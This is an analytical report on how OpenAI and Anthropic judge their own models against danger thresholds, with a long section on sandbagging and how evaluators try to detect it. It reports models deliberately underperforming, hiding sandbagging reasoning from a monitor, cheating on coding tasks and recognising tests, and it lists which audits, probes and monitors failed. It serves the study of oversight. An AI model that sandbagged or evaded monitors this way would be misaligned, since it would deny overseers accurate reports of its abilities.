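That word still mattered because of the halt clause. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28 and declared the threshold crossed on September 1. By then its new safeguards were in place, so the clause required no further stop. This sequence is consistent with a company building its safeguards while it finished its tests, but also with one trying to avoid a formal halt. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

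OpenAI's other ratings show that it does not always prefer the lower verdict. On one biology test, Astra scored 63% against a cut-off of 80%. The model had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, above the cut-off. This is a good way to avoid underestimating a model, but it added little burden for OpenAI because the company already applied the High safeguards for biology to its earlier models.

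### Can a danger rating advertise?

A customer who wants to find security flaws before criminals do may see a Critical rating as a recommendation. *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a commentary on the August pause, compares earlier warnings from AI companies to muscle-flexing at a product launch. Limited access can add to the appeal, because a tool that only a few trusted partners are allowed to use sounds powerful.

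OpenAI had defensive products to sell. Its *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5, two months after the Critical verdict. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. It urges governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity and to get advanced AI to defenders. OpenAI would profit from that spending. But the paper also calls for security requirements on AI developers, which would cost OpenAI money, and its advice may be sound even if OpenAI benefits from it.

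The main evidence against the suspicion is how much OpenAI gave up. It delayed a major product, left computers idle and added checks that annoyed paying customers. *The Price of Safety Claims* argues that these sacrifices set the August announcement apart from the usual warnings. A rival also used the pause to its advantage. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the behavior that might require a pause. OpenAI could have advertised Astra's perfect test score and new discoveries without calling the model Critical.

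The two motives can work together. Suppose each week of delay costs a company $100 million, and a danger rating eventually brings in $50 million of extra business. If the safeguards will take another 25 days, declaring the danger at once costs about $357 million in delay, for a net loss of about $307 million. The company gains only if it waits until the safeguards are less than half a week from completion. A company with these incentives would first stay quiet and then advertise the danger, so both suspicions would be true of it at different times.

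OpenAI's announcement of August 7 is weaker evidence of good faith than it appears on these numbers. It came 25 days before the company declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, but the July breach had already forced OpenAI to stop much of its work, so the announcement may account for only part of the cost of delay. The true figures are unknown, but if the announcement added only $10 million a week, the total would be about $36 million, and the company would come out $14 million ahead by speaking early.

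Marketing probably influenced how OpenAI presented the Critical verdict more than the verdict itself. The company had concrete evidence of Astra's ability and made real sacrifices before the release. Nobody has published sales figures showing whether the rating attracted more customers than the restrictions drove away. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* observed in August that there was no referee. OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the Critical level and that it was safe enough to sell.

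## Anthropic's judgments of its own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sets its own danger thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one. The dispute over OpenAI was mostly about how the company read a fixed text. Anthropic, by contrast, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some revisions came just as its models approached a threshold.

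### Safeguards or a pause

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0. If a model exceeded a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to the next level of capability. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

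PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic hoped that the prospect of a pause would push its staff to build safeguards early and that other companies would copy the policy. But that prospect also gave Anthropic a reason to prefer the verdict that a model had not crossed the threshold.

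After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several tries. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed elicitation produced worse results.

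### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, though it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required the safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not yet do so for Opus 4.

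Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the safeguards. Separate AI systems monitored conversations and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related answers. Anthropic protected the model's files with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. It said it might relax these measures if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

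This burden of proof gives a developer a reason to test well. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and its test never gives a false alarm. Under "crossed unless ruled out", it can skip the safeguards only if a clean result brings that chance down to 5% or less.

| Chance that the test catches a real crossing | Chance of a crossing after a clean result | Chance of avoiding safeguards under "not crossed unless shown" | Chance of avoiding safeguards under "crossed unless ruled out" |
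|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 94% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 82% | 0% |
| 90% | 4% | 73% | 73% |

The company does best with the weakest test if the rule is "not crossed unless shown", but a weak test is useless to it if the rule is "crossed unless ruled out". The second rule works only if somebody other than the developer estimates how good the test is, because otherwise a company could run the 20% test and describe it as the 90% one.

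Once safeguards exist, a company that can live with them also has little incentive to prove that it doesn't need them. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its caution protected the public, but the company acknowledged that, because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act.

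Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard earlier that May. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 of the policy also excluded sophisticated insiders in general and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied.

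*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 and had not publicly done so. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. If so, Anthropic dropped the promise at least seven months before it reached ASL-3.

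### Sixteen employees

Another threshold concerns AI that can do AI research. If models speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

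Anthropic had tested for this with benchmark tasks, but its models learned to do nearly all of them. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that one system card described the scores on every AI research test as close to the maximum. When a model scores that high, the test no longer shows how much more the model can do.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

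METR (2026) reviewed this evidence and found it inadequate. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer. METR then wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the report.

The second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still criticized the survey on several grounds:

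- The lowest option covered everything from 0% to 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model had crossed. METR suggested adding an option for "very unlikely", below 1%.
- The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input for "ruling out" the threshold, or ruling it in. The table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
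- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. Anyone who had misread the question in the other direction kept their answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

Employees may also misjudge a model's ability. According to the critic on LessWrong, heavy users of Claude at Anthropic reported that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and an average of more than three. The critic suspected that these figures were inflated, and earlier METR research cited in the thread found that people overestimated how much AI helped them. That error would make a survey overstate a model's ability, whereas the framing of the Opus 4.6 survey led it to understate ability, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

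METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, and it removed nothing from the text.

Anthropic said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model was judged to have crossed the threshold. The policy required a similar analysis for models that crossed it, so the promise made the survey's result matter less.

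### The end of the pause pledge

Two weeks after publishing its verdict on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what the company thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would publish safety goals it described as nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts would review the reports in some circumstances.

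Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. And one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. On the last point, it cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

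Anthropic cited competition more prominently in its comments to the press. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

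The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Some argued that no AI company's safety commitments could now be trusted, and asked why anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep it.

The critics are right that a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company. Even in 2023, competition from rivals was the most predictable cause of that harm. But Anthropic had said from the start that the later safety levels would probably need cooperation from governments, and it had hoped that the dangers would be obvious enough by then to bring this about. A company that pauses alone may also hand the lead to a less careful one. That is a serious argument against the pledge, but Anthropic could have raised it just as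 easily when it made the pledge.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Version 3.0 also gave a new description of the AI research threshold: AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

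The choice matters because doubling researchers' productivity does not double progress, which also depends on computing power. If progress grew with the square root of productivity, for instance, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling progress would take four times the productivity. If the threshold were instead doubled productivity, the employees who said Claude had doubled their output would have been reporting something close to a crossing.

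As its models improved, Anthropic kept concluding that they had not crossed the threshold. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview combined task-based tests, another staff survey and examples of where the model fell short of human researchers. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold because it was "not close to substituting" for research staff.

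Insiders can make that comparison with staff more easily than they can measure progress, but it doesn't show how much models speed up research. Models could double the pace of research while people still chose its direction. METR had warned in its review of the Opus 4.6 report that AI could dramatically accelerate progress without replacing every researcher.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

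METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2, a difference too small for any available method to detect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had applied the stricter rule to Opus 4 because of similar uncertainty about biological weapons. For AI research, it resolved the uncertainty in its own favor, much as OpenAI had done over autonomy in February.

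A company could also count how much of its research AI does, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If models did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would finish only about 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75). The speedup could be larger if the models also helped with tasks that people led.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's own measurement came on November 5. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and had interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

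The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

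Even with an exact measurement, a defensible calculation could have supported either verdict. If the pace of progress doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is below the threshold. But Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy used 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period, the acceleration since 2018–2024 is larger than METR's figure.

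Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, and again decided that the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to that decision given METR's estimate. He wrote that such verdicts are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good.

Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about biology. Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and in September described it as the point at which a model could replace the rare experts such work depends on. In trials of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged the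 model to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have put it above.

### Badly drawn, or about to bind?

A company may rewrite a threshold because the old wording doesn't work, or because the old wording is about to cost it something. The changes to Anthropic's policy went in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
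| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Narrower protection against insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause, but regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2, 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress, not productivity | Harder to cross |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

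The timing of the changes alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Vague wording often causes no trouble until a model approaches the threshold it describes, so an honest company would also make many of its fixes late. The direction of the changes is more informative. Anthropic mostly added duties to disclose and review, while relaxing those that could delay a model.

The claim that the thresholds were badly drawn has good support. Outside readers had asked what "doubling" meant, and a team with 11 weeks of unusual access could only narrow its estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9. The new wording is also better in one respect, because METR could at least try to measure a rate of progress and dispute the company's answer.

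But an ambiguous threshold doesn't justify dropping the pause. Anthropic could have written a clearer threshold, or applied the safeguards when in doubt, as it did with Opus 4. The decision to drop the pause depended on the company's other reasons, which concerned the drawbacks of pausing and whether the safeguards were achievable. Anthropic also said openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Most likely, the thresholds were badly drawn and the pledge was about to constrain the company.

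Better evidence could show which of the two explanations fits a future change. The company could publish its verdict on the same model under both the old and the new wording, to show whether the revision changed the result. It could announce a revision well before testing the next model, or apply it only to later ones. Dated internal records would help most, since they would show whether staff complained about the wording before or after they learned how a model had scored. Congressional investigators obtained such records from the FDA, but nobody has obtained them for an AI company's thresholds.

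### A six-week delay

In August 2026, Anthropic suggested that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it, though no pledge required this. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei feared criminals would misuse the model or that it would take unauthorized actions such as hacking. The systems meant to block misuse were not yet good enough for a model of that ability.

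The limit on employees matters especially for the AI research threshold, because a model can speed up a company's research before any customer has used it. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using its most advanced models to train new ones. It has given METR and two other organizations "employee-like access" to its models, which should make it harder for the company to present evidence selectively.

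The delay is evidence that Anthropic will still give up revenue for safety, although announcing it can also advertise a powerful model. Amodei presented the delay as an example for the rest of the industry and called for legislation that would let a federal body order pauses in training. He said the company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The 2023 policy required a pause to last until the company met a safety standard written in advance, but the length of this delay depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

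## Models that underperform on purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic judged their models partly by test scores, which are informative only if the model performs as well as it can. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. The developer may cause it, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to reduce emissions during tests, or the model may do it without the developer's direction. In either case, the result can look the same as a low score from a poorly run test.

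### Three reasons for a low score

Weak elicitation is the best-documented reason a model scores below its ability. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score, for example, jumped once it had better tools. Refusals can also lower a score. On its biology tests, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers. This raised the model's score on virology problems from 56% to 63%, where the cut-off was 31%, and its score on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols from 41% to 45%, still below the cut-off of 54%. The adjustment accounts for questions the model openly declined, but not for those it deliberately answered wrong.

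A developer could also train a model to hide an ability. Nobody has publicly caught an AI company doing this to deceive evaluators, but researchers have built such models for experiments. A developer could even do it by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that training a model to stop refusing may teach it to underperform instead.

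Developers also restrict abilities openly. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, which Mythos 5 lacked. Anthropic disclosed the difference, so this was not sandbagging, but an evaluator with access only to Fable 5 could have badly underestimated the underlying model's abilities.

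There is less evidence that models underperform without being told to. In most experiments, researchers tell the model to underperform. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers asked models to hit a series of target scores on 200 exam questions. DeepSeek-V3, which normally scored 80%, missed the targets below that level by an average of 11 points, while QwQ-32B missed such targets by an average of 56 points. This shows that some models can control their scores when asked, but not that they are inclined to do so on their own.

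Other experiments give the model a motive. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the model learns that if it scores high on a dangerous-capability test, it will be modified and could no longer pursue its goal. But the researchers also supply the goal and tell the model to underperform covertly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites stronger evidence, a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models underperformed strategically of their own accord. The researchers had constructed the scenarios, so the study cannot show how often models do this in a company's real tests.

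### Five models and a team of auditors

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an experiment with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic to test whether auditors could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four auditors had to work out which were underperforming and on which tests.

The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, advanced science questions and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored at least 10 percentage points below their true ability on one or more tests. The other three were not underperforming on purpose, though the first team had given some of them odd habits, such as switching languages partway through an answer, to confuse the auditors. The auditors could compare each model with a small one that they knew was not underperforming on purpose.

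To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each guilty model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was. They also had to support their accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough. Without the limit on false alarms, they could have won by accusing every model.

They had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They did not learn their results between the two phases.

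| Model | Truth | Suspicion after the first phase | Suspicion after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. They were highly suspicious of all three innocent models, and their report called Cedar, a guilty model, "the only model that should be deployed". The scoring rules may have encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but their ranking was still wrong.

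The auditors misjudged Yew, for example, because they overestimated its ability. Yew was a copy of the small model they already trusted, altered only to look larger. They expected more from a model of that apparent size, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, seemed suspicious. An automated tool also flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions because it was so close to half. Auditors need some idea of a model's true ability to recognize underperformance.

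### Ten methods

The institute tried ten methods in all, some of them only after the game, when everyone knew which models were guilty.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on innocent models |
| Prompts meant to improve performance | Often helped innocent models as much as guilty ones |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Guilty models did not give themselves away |
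| Probes for deception | Flagged Cedar correctly, failed on Oak and gave false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding random noise inside the model | Sometimes raised a guilty model's score, but costly and unreliable |
| Breaking internal activity into recognizable features | Found some suspicious features that were hard to interpret |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored both guilty models' full performance, but improved some innocent ones |
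| Training on a different test | Worked against broad underperformance but not selective underperformance |
| Training the model not to refuse | Did not improve the guilty models |

A probe is a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, here a pattern associated with dishonesty. The best evidence in the first phase came from the probes, which gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But the auditors did not rely on them, partly because they also reacted to harmless habits of speech in Baobab. More recent work has not fixed this weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes perform differently from one model to another and struggle to recognize unfamiliar types of deception.

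In the second phase, the auditors took a single correct answer by a stronger model and trained suspect models to reproduce it. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been holding back, and the auditors correctly changed their verdict. They also became less suspicious of Maple. But they ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, so they missed Oak, and they never trained Yew. They finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Later analysis suggested that with more time they would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew.

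Even then, some false alarms would have been hard to avoid. One correct answer raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points. The trusted model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Nearly every model got much better at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

### Restoring the score without finding the culprit

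False alarms are a serious problem when accusing a model of deception, but less so when judging whether it has crossed a threshold. If one correct example raises a model's score by 10 points, the original score probably understated its ability, even if the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on correct examples before testing them for dangerous abilities, without first proving that anything is wrong.

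A developer could object that such training teaches a skill instead of revealing one. The objection has some force, because training on one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, although Oak had deliberately underperformed by only 13. So the parties should agree before the test whether the score after training counts. There is a good case for counting it if attackers could train the model themselves, for instance because anyone can download it.

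The method also has practical limits. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside evaluators often lack the access needed to train a model. Good examples may be hard to produce for long, open-ended work. Training on an easier test is a poor substitute because it may not restore an ability that the model hides selectively.

The game was closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to that of a scheming model. The first team trained the underperformance directly into Cedar and Oak, so neither had to reason about when to hold back. A model that reasoned about this might reveal its plan and be easier to catch, but it might also resist the training that worked on Cedar. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom add that the models trained to underperform were not structurally different from models without that training that nobody had elicited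 well. That makes some of the auditors' mistakes more understandable.

The auditors' results also depended on how well the other team had prepared its models. In a 40-hour trial game with five simpler models, the auditors caught one of the two that were underperforming on purpose and raised no false alarms. Two games with one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

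### Scoring worse than a guesser

Forensic psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people who fake memory loss or brain injury, perhaps to win compensation or avoid punishment. In one of their tests, the person answers a series of multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows none of the answers will still get some right by luck, so a person who scores well below that level must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

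Suppose the test has 100 questions with four options each. A person who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance on each question and gets 25 right on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3.

Guessers' scores therefore mostly fall between about 16 and 34.

| Score out of 100 | Chance that a guesser scores this low or lower |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
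| 16 | 2% |
| 12 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000 |

A score of 10 is strong evidence of faking, and the examiner can recognize it without knowing the person's true ability, which the institute's auditors had to guess. But a score of 25 does not show that the person is honest, since a faker could get it by answering at random. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that people who fake incapacity rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

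Cacioli tried the idea in a preregistered study of three small language models, which were told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. Cacioli predicted that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below 10%.

None of the three models did, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi largely did not follow the instruction. Llama did worse than usual, but mainly because it favored certain positions in the list, choosing option E or F for 58% of its answers regardless of the question. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points when it was supposed to be failing.

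In another part of the study, Cacioli gave the models about 167 questions in each subject and told them to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen got about 4 of the economics questions right (2.4%), when guessing would give about 17. Phi also fell below chance. So these two models could identify right answers well enough to avoid them, but did not do so when given the general instruction to underperform.

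The study tested only small models that were cooperating with an explicit instruction to underperform. Larger models might respond differently. Cacioli suggests checking for a sudden preference for certain answer positions, which would have exposed Llama at once. But according to the follow-up study on option order, a skilled model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

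Below-chance testing has a more basic problem when the verdict depends on a threshold, because a model can deliberately miss the threshold and still score far above chance. If the cut-off on the 100-question test is 60, a model that could score 80 needs to drop only to 59, which is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which is still too high to suggest that it was avoiding the right answers.

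### Reading the reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may reveal that it is holding back. OpenAI tested this with a second AI system, a monitor that read only the reasoning and looked for sandbagging. On the dangerous-knowledge test, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, even when OpenAI had told the model to hide them, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's.

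On a private programming test, it caught none of Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol had not underperformed on that test even when told to. This weakens a suggestion in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) that tests with structured answers, such as programming, may be more reliable than multiple choice.

Astra hid its reasoning about sandbagging only when instructed to evade detection, not when OpenAI just mentioned that a monitor was present. But even without that instruction, the first stage of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the dangerous-knowledge test. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

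Evaluators may also have less written reasoning to read in future. The UK institute estimated that Astra could solve about half of mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning. The equivalent time for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. Some of the gain may come from problems that Astra had seen in training.

Another approach, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, is to show that a model lacks the skills it would need to deceive its evaluators. If a model does badly on tests of whether it understands its own situation and can get around oversight, it very likely cannot scheme successfully. This argument was reasonable for the Gemini models they examined, but Astra's results show how quickly it can stop holding.

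The argument is also partly circular, because a model could underperform on the tests of deception too. OpenAI tested for a version of this problem by asking Astra to make its reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Astra could make it harder but apparently not easier. This is mildly reassuring, because a model could give OpenAI false confidence only by seeming easier to monitor than it is.

### Models that recognize tests

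A model can sandbag only when it matters if it recognizes that it is being tested. System cards and related reports from 2026 show that the newest models recognize tests more often than their predecessors. The figures below come from different measures, so they are comparable only within each row.

| Test and measure | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed work of OpenAI employees; the written reasoning mentions a test | Astra, 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% |
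| Apollo Research's deception scenarios; the written reasoning mentions a test | Astra, 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% |
| Anthropic's automated audits; internal activity links recognizing a test to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Claude Opus 5.5, 36% |

At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of trials run by Apollo, a research group that studies deceptive AI. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rate of bad behavior in its scenarios was not substantial evidence about the model either way. Within months, Chinese developers' models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

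Recognizing a test changes some models' behavior more than others'. In June, Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on what the model did. In November, the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described adding one line to a programming task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but the difference is large.

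In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a paper from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was false. All six models also behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real work, so recognizing a test does not always make a model look better.

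These studies mostly measure behavior, such as whether models cheat or respect a restriction, but a threshold verdict depends on what models can do. A model that recognizes a capability test might try harder, and recognition lowers its score only if the model also has a reason to do badly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic's latest card gives the 43% figure with little indication of how, or how much, recognition changed the model's choices. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount a result.

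Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, describes replaying real conversations with a new model in place of the old one. Models then suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use. The method is better suited to detecting everyday misconduct than to measuring dangerous abilities, because few ordinary users ask for help with a biological weapon, so such a request is itself a sign of a test. It could work better for measuring AI research ability, since employees already use the models for the work the threshold describes.

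### Doubt that more testing cannot remove

The possibility of sandbagging weakens a "not crossed" verdict even if it is small. Take again a company that thinks there is a 30% chance its model has crossed a threshold, and needs a clean test result to bring that down to 5%. A test that catches 90% of real crossings would normally be enough. But suppose there is some chance, s, that a model above the threshold would hold back and pass unnoticed. The chance of a clean result from such a model is then

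s + (1 − s) × 0.1.

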